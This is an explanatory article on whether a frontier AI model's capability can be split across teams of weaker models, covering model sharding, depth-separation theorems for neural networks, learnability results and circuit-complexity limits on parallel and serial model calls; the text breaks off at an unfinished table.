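# Can a frontier model's capability be split across weaker models without loss?

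## What it means to split a capability without loss

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Some proposals in AI safety would replace such a model with a team of weaker ones, in the hope that people can check the weak models and the messages between them more easily than one very strong system. These proposals depend on whether the team can match the strong model. A team means several models, or several calls to one model, plus a program that passes messages between them. "Weaker" can mean fewer parameters, fewer layers, narrower training or lower test scores. "Match" covers range of tasks, cost and speed as well as accuracy, so a team that gives the same answers but handles fewer tasks, costs a hundred times as much or takes a week has lost capability.

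The question does not define what counts as a part. The definition matters a great deal, as the internal structure of a single large model shows.

### What a large model consists of

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another in a series of layers. Each layer has many units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The results go to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good.

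Essentially all large language models are transformers, a type of network that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe plainly in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the input layer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Every later layer has two stages. In the attention stage, the vector at each position takes in a weighted mix of the vectors at earlier positions, which moves information from one word to another. In the feed-forward stage, the layer transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a next token. One run from input to next token is called a forward pass. To produce longer text, the model adds the new token to its input and runs again. Before answering, it often writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, which become input for what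 follows.

Theorists describe such calculations as circuits. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, connected by wires that carry results from one gate to the next and never loop back. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another however many helpers are available. Its width is the number of gates that compute side by side in one layer.

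Adding eight numbers, two at a time, shows the difference. It always takes seven additions, so the size is seven. A person who keeps a running total needs seven steps in a row. Four people who each add one pair and then combine their sums finish in three steps.

The same counting works for networks. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count the depth of a toy network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer adds two steps, a multiplication and the simple function. The second adds four, because summing four products in pairs takes two more steps, and the output adds three. The depth is therefore nine, although most people would say the network has two or three layers.

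### The trivial split

Without further conditions, a frontier model's capability can be split across weaker models without loss. Any neural network is already a circuit, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, so every frontier model can be split into gates that each do one small calculation. Wiring the gates together reproduces the frontier model, though no gate could do anything dangerous or clever on its own.

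Engineers carry out a coarser version of this split every day. The largest model in DeepSeek's V4 report (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters in 61 layers and works with vectors of 7,168 numbers. Each layer contains 384 sub-networks called routed experts. For each token, the model uses six of them in each layer, plus one other expert that is always active. It uses about 49 billion parameters to produce each token.

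A model of this kind is too large for one chip. Engineers usually spread one out by assigning successive groups of layers to different chips, cutting a single matrix multiplication into pieces, or putting different experts on different chips (*MegaScale-Infer*, 2025). For DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 320 chips as the smallest unit for generating text, with one expert on each chip. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 144 chips.

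These chips exchange results constantly. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts four exchanges per layer for a conventional transformer on a large number of chips, or 320 per token for an 80-layer model. The chips exchange long lists of numbers that a human reader can't interpret. Splitting a frontier-scale model into hundreds of pieces this way loses no accuracy, but it doesn't make the model any easier to check.

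The question is also trivial if the number of parts is unlimited. Any function with a finite input fits in a lookup table that lists the right output for every possible input, and each row could be a separate, very weak part. For a 100-bit input, the table has about 10^30 rows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such tables by requiring that a circuit's size stay within some fixed power of the number of parameters in the network.

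### Conditions that give the question content

To be useful, the question therefore has to specify how weak each part is. A part could be anything from a single gate to a model just short of the frontier. Neither extreme is much help for building a system that people can check, because a reader learns nothing from a single gate, and a near-frontier model may be as hard to check as the frontier model itself.

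It also has to say how much the parts may tell each other. Theorists have a whole field for this, communication complexity, which Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, introduce with its standard example: Alice holds one piece of the input, Bob holds the other, and the problem is to find the smallest number of bits they must exchange to compute the answer. For language models the limit can be severe. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), a token carries about 15 bits, while the internal vector at one position, in a model with vectors of 2,560 numbers, carries about 40,960. A team that communicates in text would need some 2,700 tokens to send as many bits as one such vector holds. (Whether the receiving model would have any use for all of them is unclear.)

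Whether people can read the messages is separate from how long they are. There is no precise test for readability, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two rough ones. The first is to check whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the message alone. The second is to ask what training rewarded. Text from a model that learned to imitate human writing has a decent chance of meaning what it appears to mean. That chance falls if later training rewards the text mainly for leading to correct answers.

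The number of calls also matters. A single model that writes a 1,000-token chain of thought already makes 1,000 linked calls to the same network, each of which takes the tokens from earlier calls as input. Any comparison between a team and "one model" therefore needs a stated limit on how much the one model may write before it answers, because a team that looks impressive against a single forward pass may look ordinary against the same model with an hour to reason.

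Who does the splitting is the condition people most easily overlook. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tested nine models on typed requests to edit a 3D scene. One sub-task was to work out which objects a request referred to. A model with half a billion parameters got 5% of these right when it handled the whole request. After Gowda gave that sub-task to an ordinary program, the score rose to 91%, and seven of the other eight models, some of them frontier models, scored exactly the same.

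The scores agree because in 31 of 32 editing operations the program had picked out the objects before it called the model, which it could do because a person had named every object. A programmer and a labeller therefore supplied the capability in this experiment, and the small model did not gain it. Naming an unlabelled object was the one sub-task that Gowda could not hand over to the program, and there the size of the model still mattered. The smallest model got 67% and the two strongest got 100%, though on only nine test items.

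The result may differ when a model divides the task. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) tested all nine pairings of three model sizes from one family, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, as decomposer (the model that divides the task) and worker. It reports that, overall, making the worker larger helped more than making the decomposer larger, so dividing the task was apparently not the bottleneck on those tasks. This is weak evidence about tasks that nobody knows how to divide well.

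### Splitting by input, by step and by skill

Vote counting is a split by input. Each table counts its own pile of ballots and reports a few totals. Nobody needs to see all the ballots, because the totals contain everything that matters about each pile. Many systems for reading long documents work the same way, with each model call getting one chunk and a manager combining the reports. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) studies a formal version in which the agents hold equal shares of the input and send each other one token at a time. The method suits checking a novel for contradictions much less, since two sentences that contradict each other may be in different readers' chapters, and neither reader may notice anything wrong.

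A split by step forms a chain in which each call receives the previous call's output. Suppose nobody can translate a letter directly from Finnish into Korean, but one person can translate it into English and another can translate the English into Korean. The second translator never sees the Finnish, so anything the English version left out is lost.

Some tasks have to be done largely in sequence, no matter who does them. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many of the blanks can be filled independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others. Adding people would therefore speed up a stack of easy puzzles but would do little to speed up one hard puzzle, even if both took the same total effort.

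The third kind of split is by knowledge or skill, as when a family doctor sends a patient to a heart specialist. Neither doctor has to learn all of medicine, but the family doctor must know enough to suspect a heart problem. DeepSeek used this split while training V4. It produced separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists did and released that model.

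Real systems mix these freely. A hospital divides patients among wards, treatment into stages and staff into professions, all at once.

### Existing, findable, affordable

"The task can be split" may mean that a split exists, that someone can find it or train the parts to carry it out, or that the resulting system is affordable. People often argue for one of these claims and then conclude another.

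A task can be divisible in principle and the split can still fail in training. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 parameters, gives a small example. The task is to compute a·b + c·d and keep only the last digit, which can be divided between one network that multiplies and another that adds. The adding network reached 100% accuracy on its training examples. In one training run, however, it had only memorised them, so the pair of networks scored 97% on sums the adder had seen in training and 10%, about chance, on sums it had not. In another run the adder had learned to add, and the scores were 98% and 99%. A single network could learn the entire formula, given enough examples and a training penalty that discourages memorising.

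A weaker model can also be capable of a task in principle but need more working space than is practical. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can determine whether a route connects two points in a network of n points, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of n. However, it needs n³ blank tokens as working space. For 128 points, that is about 2.1 million tokens, twice the longest input that DeepSeek's V4 accepts.

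Splitting a capability can also reduce the computation needed. In Gowda's experiment, it cut the small model's average output from 1,385 tokens per call to 26 and the time for a full run from 92 seconds to 11, even though the divided version made more calls. Those figures exclude the work of writing the program and labelling the scene.

### What asymptotic results leave open

Much of the theory on these questions is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the resources a task requires grow as inputs get longer without limit. A typical theorem states that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve a certain problem for inputs of every length. Any actual model has a fixed number of layers, but it may still solve the problem for every input it is given, because those inputs have limited length.

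Merrill and Sabharwal calculate how many layers suffice for a transformer to recognize patterns that a machine with a small fixed memory could check by reading a string once from start to finish. Under standard conjectures, transformers of fixed depth fail on some of these patterns once the strings are long enough. However, roughly 4 log₂ n + 5 layers suffice for strings of n symbols. By their figures, a model with 32 layers can handle strings of up to 107 symbols, and one with 80 layers can handle up to 440,000. The impossibility theorem applies to both models, but it hardly matters in practice for the larger one.

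They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on a hard example, tracking the combined effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects. Taking the best of several training runs, they found that each doubling of the length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. But the formula was a poor guide to what any particular model could do. Their fitted line puts a 24-layer model at around 310 shuffles, where the formula guarantees fewer than 30.

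Such theorems are also usually about worst cases and exact answers. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a problem may be hard to parallelise in general even if most instances that come up in practice are not, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is relating these formal results to how trained models behave.

Inferring limits from test scores is no safer. In February 2026, Yuan and colleagues said that a best score of 29.2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, reflected the intrinsic difficulty of exact reasoning about discrete structures. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September, though that figure may include the easier tiers.

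## Theorems on depth and width in simple networks

A network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, provided the layer is wide enough. Extra depth is therefore never necessary for approximating such functions, and theorists study how much width it saves. A depth separation is a theorem that a small deep network can approximate some function that no small shallower network can. These theorems are relevant to teams of models because models working in parallel resemble a wide network and models working in a chain resemble a deep one.

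Theorists usually count depth as the number of hidden layers plus one for the output layer, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a finer count that also includes the steps needed to add up each unit's inputs.

### The sawtooth

Most depth separations are asymptotic, but the best-known example also gives exact numbers at any size. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, built it from the tent map, which rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at x = 1.

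Two units can compute it. Each is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one alone. On the range from 0 to 1, the tent map is

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

The first term rises with a slope of 2. The second is zero until x reaches ½, then lowers the overall slope to −2.

Applying the map to its own output doubles the number of teeth. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. It traces another as x goes from ½ to 1. Two applications therefore give four straight pieces, three give eight, and k give 2^k.

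A single hidden layer can't multiply pieces in this way. The graph of one ReLU has one bend, so a weighted sum of m ReLUs has at most m bends and m + 1 straight pieces. *On the Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Holstermann, 2023) gives the exact maximum number of pieces for deeper networks with one input. If every hidden layer has at least three units, this maximum is the product of n + 1 over all hidden layers, where n is a layer's width.

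With k = 20, the sawtooth has 1,048,576 pieces. A chain of 20 two-unit networks computes it exactly with 40 units in all, and the chain can be a single network called 20 times. To do the same, an ensemble that averages the outputs of one-hidden-layer networks with 1,000 units each needs at least 1,049 members, and so more than a million units, because each member contributes at most 1,000 bends and the sawtooth has 1,048,575.

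Most of the reduction in units comes from the first few extra layers. One hidden layer of 1,024 units can compute ten applications of the tent map, so two such layers, with 2,048 units in total, can compute all twenty. Four layers of 32 units, 128 in total, also suffice. A team can therefore be much shallower than the twenty-layer network if its members are somewhat wider.

Each network in the chain passes only one number to the next, but that number must be precise. The tent map has a slope of 2 or −2, so each step doubles any small error in the number it receives. An error of one millionth in the first network's output grows by a factor of 2^19 over the remaining steps, to about half the height of the graph. If the networks rounded their outputs to three decimal places, the result would be noise after about ten steps.

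### Ruling out a close match

Few applications need an exact match, and counting bends does not show that an approximate match is hard to achieve. An ensemble might miss most of the bends and still come close enough.

To rule this out, Telgarsky takes 2^k evenly spaced points at which the sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1, and checks only whether the approximating function is above or below ½ at each. A function with t straight pieces can switch sides at most 2t − 1 times, so it divides the points into at most 2t runs and stays on one side of ½ throughout each run. Because the sawtooth alternates, the function is wrong on at least a third of the points in any run of three or more. Runs of one or two points contain at most 4t points in total, so the function is wrong on at least (2^k − 4t)/3 points overall.

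For k = 20, an ensemble of 131 networks with 1,000 units each still misclassifies at least one-sixth of the points, compared with half for guessing. Approximation may therefore require fewer networks than an exact match, which takes 1,049, but it still requires far more units than a 40-unit chain.

The same argument also applies to networks with several hidden layers. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended it to many other kinds of unit and to the average distance between two functions. For every whole number k, a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that differs by at least 1/64 on average from any function computed by a network with at most k layers and 2^k units. The result holds because the bound on the number of oscillations has the number of layers in its exponent and the number of units only in its base.

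Replacing width with depth is easier in principle. Holstermann proved that narrow deep networks can compute any function that a wide shallow ReLU network computes, as long as the function is zero outside a bounded region. The theorem doesn't show that this is practical, because its upper bound on the number of layers needed to replace one hidden layer of N units grows like N⁴ for a single input and like N^1,210 for ten inputs.

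### Averages, chains and votes

Averaging the outputs of several networks is equivalent to using one wider network of the same depth, whatever functions the members compute. Suppose an ensemble has N members, each of depth k and width w. Each member's output is a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer, so the average is a weighted sum of all those units, with every weight divided by N. Placing the members side by side and connecting their last hidden layers to one output gives a single network of depth k and width N × w that computes exactly the same function as the ensemble.

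Any theorem that rules out depth-k networks below a certain width therefore applies to the whole ensemble. If the function needs width W at that depth, the ensemble needs at least W/w members, however varied they are and however well anyone has trained them. (How ensembles do on ordinary tasks is a matter for experiments.)

Conversely, an engineer can split a network with a single hidden layer into an ensemble without loss, because its hidden units don't connect to each other. The split requires scaling up the output weights to cancel the ensemble's averaging. With two or more hidden layers, an ensemble is more restricted than a wide network of the same total size, because no connections run between its members.

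These lower bounds don't apply to a chain, because chaining networks adds depth. Their hidden layers add up, so twenty networks of depth 2 make one network of depth 21.

Voting converts each member's output to a yes or a no before the count. This step is nonlinear, so the members' outputs act as one more hidden layer. A vote among depth-k networks is therefore a network of depth k + 1, and a lower bound for depth k doesn't apply to it.

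This extra step hardly helps on the sawtooth. The output of a 1,000-unit member can switch at most 1,001 times as x goes from 0 to 1, and the majority can switch only where some member does. A vote therefore needs at least 1,048 members to get every point right, one fewer than the minimum for averaging. Telgarsky also proved a bound for weighted sums of decision trees, a widely used method in which each tree puts the input through a series of yes-or-no tests and returns a fixed value for each outcome. These sums need more than 2^(k³) tree nodes in total to come close to the function computed with 2k³ + 8 layers. For other functions, the nonlinear step in a vote can help enormously.

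### One extra layer

The sawtooth separates networks that differ greatly in depth. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) showed that a single extra layer can matter as much. Its example is a function that takes a point in d-dimensional space and depends almost entirely on the point's distance from the origin. A depth-3 network can compute this function with a width that grows roughly as d^4.75. Any depth-2 network whose width is less than exponential in d has a mean squared error above some fixed constant, whatever its weights. The theorem covers nearly all commonly used kinds of unit.

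The calculation is simple with two hidden layers. The first layer approximately squares each coordinate, and the sum of the squares is the squared distance. The second layer turns that number into the output. Two small networks in a chain could do the same, with the first passing only the squared distance to the second.

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit responds only to changes in the input along a single direction. Eldan and Shamir weight functions by how often each input occurs, then break them down into waves. The waves that one unit can produce all lie in a narrow tube around a single line. A function that depends only on distance from the origin has waves in every direction equally. In a space of many dimensions, tubes cover almost none of the region far from the centre unless there are exponentially many of them.

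Averaging depth-2 networks therefore fails on this function unless their combined width is exponential, but a weighted vote among a manageable number of small depth-2 networks can compute it. The theorem allows units that output only 0 or 1. In a depth-3 network of such units, each unit in the second hidden layer is in effect a depth-2 network whose output is a vote, and the output layer adds up the votes with weights.

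For about ten years, nobody could prove an exponential gap in width between networks of two fixed depths when the shallower one had depth 3 or more. In August, Safran (2026) proved such a gap for every pair of neighbouring depths from 2 upwards in *Every Layer Counts*. For all k and d of at least 2, there is a function of d inputs, with values between 0 and 1, that a network of depth k + 1 computes exactly with width at most a constant times d⁴. Any network of depth k approximates this function with a mean squared error of at least 1/24 unless its width exceeds 2^d / (2d(k − 1)). With 100 inputs and k = 3, the shallower network would need more than about 3 × 10^27 units per layer to get below that error, while the deeper network needs at most a constant times 10^8 to compute the function exactly.

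The proof starts from a simple tent function. Each round places 2^d tiny copies of the previous function near the corners of a d-dimensional cube. One extra hidden layer can fold all the copies onto each other, so the remaining layers can handle them as one. A network without the extra layer has to handle them separately. Each unit in its first hidden layer bends the function along one flat surface, and Safran shifts the copies slightly so that no flat surface can cut more than d of them. A narrow first layer therefore leaves most copies uncut. On those copies, it does nothing that the next layer couldn't do, so the network is effectively one layer shallower and has to fit the previous round's function. Repeating the argument uses up all the hidden layers and leaves only a straight line, which cannot fit the original tent.

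This result requires the copies to be exponentially small. Enlarging them until the function has an ordinary slope moves every input exponentially far from the origin, to a distance of at least 2 to the power of a constant times (k − 1)d³. For 100 inputs, d³ is a million. Rescaling can shift the extreme quantity from the inputs to the function's slope or the required accuracy, but it can't eliminate it. The sawtooth has a similar problem because its slope is 2^k.

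Safran also proves a theorem for depths 3 and 4 that doesn't rely on extreme scales. It concerns a function with slope at most 2√d on an ordinary cube. A depth-4 network of moderate width computes this function exactly, while a depth-3 network needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first hidden layer to do so. This bound applies only to networks that are exactly right everywhere in the cube, so a small depth-3 network might still come close.

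### Why proofs for well-behaved functions are hard to find

*Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) compares Telgarsky's theorem to older results about circuits, some of which also grow exponentially when made shallower. The circuits most similar to neural networks are threshold circuits, in which the inputs are bits and each gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Transformers with a fixed number of layers are also closely related to threshold circuits. Progress on the depth of threshold circuits has largely stalled, partly because of a known obstacle.

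Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the obstacle, called the natural-proofs barrier, in 1997. Most known proofs that small circuits can't compute some function also supply a fairly fast test that distinguishes the functions small circuits can compute from random ones. Cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute some functions, called pseudorandom functions, that no fast test can distinguish from random ones. If a class of circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, a proof of the usual kind against that class would contradict this belief. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute candidate pseudorandom functions, so a separation from depth 4 upwards would probably need a new kind of proof.

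In *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) connected this barrier to ReLU networks. They considered bounded functions whose inputs mostly lie within a moderate distance of the origin and aren't too concentrated. They showed how to rebuild a network for such a function as a somewhat deeper one with small weights, in which most of the layers form a threshold circuit. If the function needs many layers, so does the circuit. A separation between ReLU depth k and some larger fixed depth, for any k from 4 upwards, would therefore give a separation for threshold circuits of depth k − 2. For k = 5, this would solve a long-standing open problem about circuits of depth 3. From k = 6 upwards, it would face the natural-proofs barrier. Safran's theorem avoids these obstacles because its inputs lie so far from the origin.

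Theorists have trouble proving that well-behaved functions need great depth. Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021), in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, call a function benign if its slope is at most some fixed power of the number of inputs and a computer can calculate it in at most exponential time. Proving that even one benign function cannot be approximated by any polynomial-size network of depth 4 would settle an old open problem in complexity theory. This barrier concerns only what people can prove and is not evidence that four layers are enough. But it does mean that no current theorem shows that a realistic, smoothly varying task needs a deep plain network.

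The evidence for well-behaved functions is better for the shallowest networks. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Reichman and Valiant, 2024) separates depth 3 from depth 2 using a function with a gentle slope and inputs no further than 1 from the origin. A depth-2 network can't approximate this function well unless the network's width or weights are exponentially large. The result depends on the choice of inputs, most of which cluster around exponentially many separate points. The paper cites a result by Daniel Hsu and colleagues that depth-2 networks of moderate width can approximate any function with a gentle slope to a fixed accuracy when the inputs are spread evenly over a cube.

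### Whether training can find the hard functions

A frontier model has only the capabilities it acquired in training. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If gradient descent can't find functions like the sawtooth, we can't use those functions to judge what splitting a frontier model would lose.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz studied this with fractals in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019). One of their tasks uses the Cantor set, which is what remains of a line after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. The network must classify each point as in the set or in a gap. A deep network can fold the pieces onto each other, much as in the sawtooth, while a shallow one needs exponentially many units to classify every point correctly.

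The difficulty of learning the task depends on which gaps the examples come from. If many come from the large gaps, a shallow network can get a good score by learning the coarse outline. If they all come from the smallest gaps, a shallow network does little better than chance. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that in this case, with enough rounds, a deep network also stays at 50% error, even if it is deep enough to represent the answer perfectly. The pieces are so small that a randomly initialised network almost certainly has no bends inside them, and without those bends the gradient is zero.

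They also trained networks on 50,000 examples from a two-dimensional version with five rounds. When the examples were spread evenly over the gaps of different sizes, deeper networks did better than shallower ones, and a sufficiently wide network of depth 5 made almost no errors. Accuracy fell sharply as the examples shifted towards the smallest gaps. On the Sierpinski triangle, another fractal they tried, the shift made no apparent difference to networks that were wide enough.

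Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient training generally fails on functions where shallow networks do no better than chance. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021), Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved part of this conjecture. They showed that if depth-3 networks can't approximate a function even slightly better than a trivial guess, then under certain technical conditions gradient descent can't train a deep network to compute it. A version of Telgarsky's sawtooth is one such function. The proof assumes smooth units and exact gradients, whereas in practice engineers estimate gradients from small batches of examples. It also doesn't cover Eldan and Shamir's function, which depth-2 networks seem able to approximate a little.

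This argument is sometimes reassuring for ensembles, but less so than it may appear, because it implies only that shallow networks can begin to learn whatever deep networks learn, not that they can match them. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, give an example where the gap persists. With 1,024 inputs, each either 1 or −1, their function adds up products of pairs of inputs, products of fours, of eights and so on, up to the product of all 1,024. Each of the ten levels accounts for a tenth of the function's variance. A deep network can learn the pairs in one layer, multiply them to get the fours in the next, and continue upwards, so the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

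A shallow network can learn the lowest levels, so the example fits the conjecture. But as the number of inputs grows, networks of any fixed depth and polynomial width have a root-mean-square error of at least a quarter of the function's typical size. The proof shows that each such network behaves almost like a polynomial of low degree, meaning one that multiplies only a few inputs together at a time. An average of low-degree polynomials is also a low-degree polynomial, so the error remains however many networks an ensemble averages, whereas a million units would be enough for the sawtooth.

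The example is still far from a frontier model. Ren and colleagues train the deep network one layer at a time, and its layers have products of their inputs built in. Their lower bound assumes smooth units and limits the size of the weights. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for a more familiar design in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They showed that gradient-based training can efficiently teach a deep convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, to handle data from an artificial grammar with many levels. Theorists conjecture that shallow networks can't learn that grammar efficiently.

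## What circuit complexity proves about parallel and serial calls

The trade-off between depth and width also applies to transformers. Theorists can analyze it using circuit complexity, the study of how large and how deep a circuit must be to solve a given problem. Circuit complexity suits teams of models well because parallel calls add to a circuit's size and serial calls add to its depth.

Circuit complexity sorts problems by how the circuits that solve them grow with input length n. A quantity grows polynomially if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³.

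TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and all but NOT can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰ because a circuit can multiply every pair of digits at once and then add up the results with a few layers of majority gates.

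NC also requires polynomial size, but lets the depth grow polylogarithmically, meaning as a fixed power of log n. One problem in NC is connectivity, which asks whether any route leads from one particular point to another, given a list of direct links between points.

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, even if every step depends on the one before. One example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional limits.

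A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P has a simple, highly parallel translation into it. The standard example is circuit evaluation, the task of computing a circuit's output from its diagram and input values. If circuit evaluation were in NC, everything in P would be too. Most theorists believe circuit evaluation is not in NC. If they are right, extra processors might still speed it up a great deal, but no polynomial number of them could cut the time to a fixed power of log n.

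### Why extra width does not help

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. The usual proof, which Kolaitis and Sengupta outline, rebuilds the transformer as a circuit. In an attention stage, each position takes a weighted average of up to n vectors. Majority gates can do the adding, multiplying and dividing in a fixed number of layers, provided each number has only about log n bits. The feed-forward stage is easier because it handles each position separately. If each transformer layer becomes 20 layers of gates, for example, a 60-layer transformer becomes a circuit with 1,200 layers, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million.

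The proof depends on how theorists model a transformer. If each number has a fixed number of bits even as inputs grow, the transformer falls into a smaller class that lacks majority gates. With unlimited precision, it can gain abilities that no real machine has. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists other choices that affect such results, including the type of attention and how the model encodes positions.

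Merrill and Sabharwal prove that making a transformer wider doesn't take it out of TC⁰, whether the width comes from longer vectors or from padding, which means adding blank tokens to the input as working space. As long as either grows only polynomially, the equivalent circuit keeps its fixed depth and polynomial size. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that fixed-depth transformers with polynomial padding can solve every problem in TC⁰.

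Width was also a poor substitute for depth when Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track shuffles. In six-layer models, each doubling of the width, from 128 up to 1,024, added only about seven shuffles to the length that the best model could handle, whereas adding about five layers doubled that length. Their fitted line gives about 310 shuffles for a model with 24 layers and a width of 512. If the width trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of around 500 trillion to match that, though this is a rough estimate extrapolated from only four widths.

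### Many members, few rounds

The same reasoning applies to a team that works in rounds. In each round, the team makes a batch of model calls in parallel, and the next round can use the results. Suppose the number of members grows polynomially with the size of the input and each call produces a short answer.

Each call is then a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size. Placing the calls of one round side by side leaves the depth unchanged and multiplies the size by the number of members, so the size stays polynomial. Running several rounds stacks these circuits, so the depth is proportional to the number of rounds. If the number of rounds is fixed, the whole team is a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size, and it can solve only problems in TC⁰.

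This holds even if each model has different training and a different role. A single fixed-depth transformer with enough padding can solve any problem that a polynomial number of specialist models can solve in three rounds of messages. The program that passes the messages must also stay within TC⁰, which still allows it to copy, sort, count and take votes. A program that did long serial computations could exceed this limit, but the added capability would then come from the program, not the models.

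Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the argument has to allow for randomness. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) does this for a majority vote among polynomially many independent answers of fixed length. The vote adds one majority gate. If, for each input, the vote is right with probability slightly above one half, repeating it enough times makes errors so rare that some set of random choices gives the right answer for every input of a given length. A circuit can have those choices built in.

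The answers have to be short because every token a model writes takes another forward pass, and those passes happen in series. For an input of n tokens, writing up to about log n tokens makes no difference. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) explains why. A text of log₂ n binary tokens has only n possible versions, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. With a larger vocabulary there are more versions, but the number is still polynomial in n. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is only about 20, so a team whose members write each other long reports can go well beyond this limit in a few rounds.

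Adding rounds can solve problems that adding members can't. A team could solve connectivity for 1,024 points by assigning one member to each ordered pair of points, which takes about a million members. In every round, the member responsible for A and B checks whether the team has already found a route from A to some third point and from that point to B. The first round finds all routes of up to two links, the second finds those of up to four, and ten rounds find them all. Each member's job is trivial. With 2,048 points, the team needs four times as many members but only one more round.

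If connectivity is outside TC⁰, as theorists believe, no polynomial number of members can solve it in a constant number of rounds as the network grows. This doesn't rule out a team that could handle 1,024 points in two rounds. A team can compute one layer of a circuit per round, so a polynomial number of members can solve any problem in NC in a polylogarithmic number of rounds.

### The conjectures behind these limits

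Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC, or even smaller than P. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the second question as open in August 2026. If TC⁰ equals P, a single round with enough members could solve every problem in P.

The limits above rely on several related conjectures. Tracking shuffles is outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. Connectivity, when links work in both directions, is outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n. A team with polylogarithmically many rounds can't solve P-complete problems unless NC equals P.

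Known proofs are far from settling these conjectures. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) shows that two-layer threshold circuits need nearly n³ connections to do slightly better than guessing on a very hard problem. Proving the conjectures would require showing that no fixed power of n is enough connections, for any fixed number of layers.

### What more serial steps make possible

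Looping adds serial steps by running the same block of layers repeatedly before the model produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal use looping to solve connectivity by the same doubling method as the team above, with two layers for each doubling. An 80-layer transformer is deep enough for 2.1 billion points by their count, though it would need about 10^28 padding tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that, with polynomial padding, a transformer that repeats a block about (log n)^d times can solve exactly the problems in TC^d. This class is like TC⁰, except that its circuits may have a depth of about (log n)^d. Together, the classes for all values of d make up NC.

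A chain of thought also adds serial steps, and a polynomially long one is enough for a transformer to solve every problem in P. In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Each new token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To read the current square, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote.

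| What grows with the input length n | What a transformer with otherwise fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
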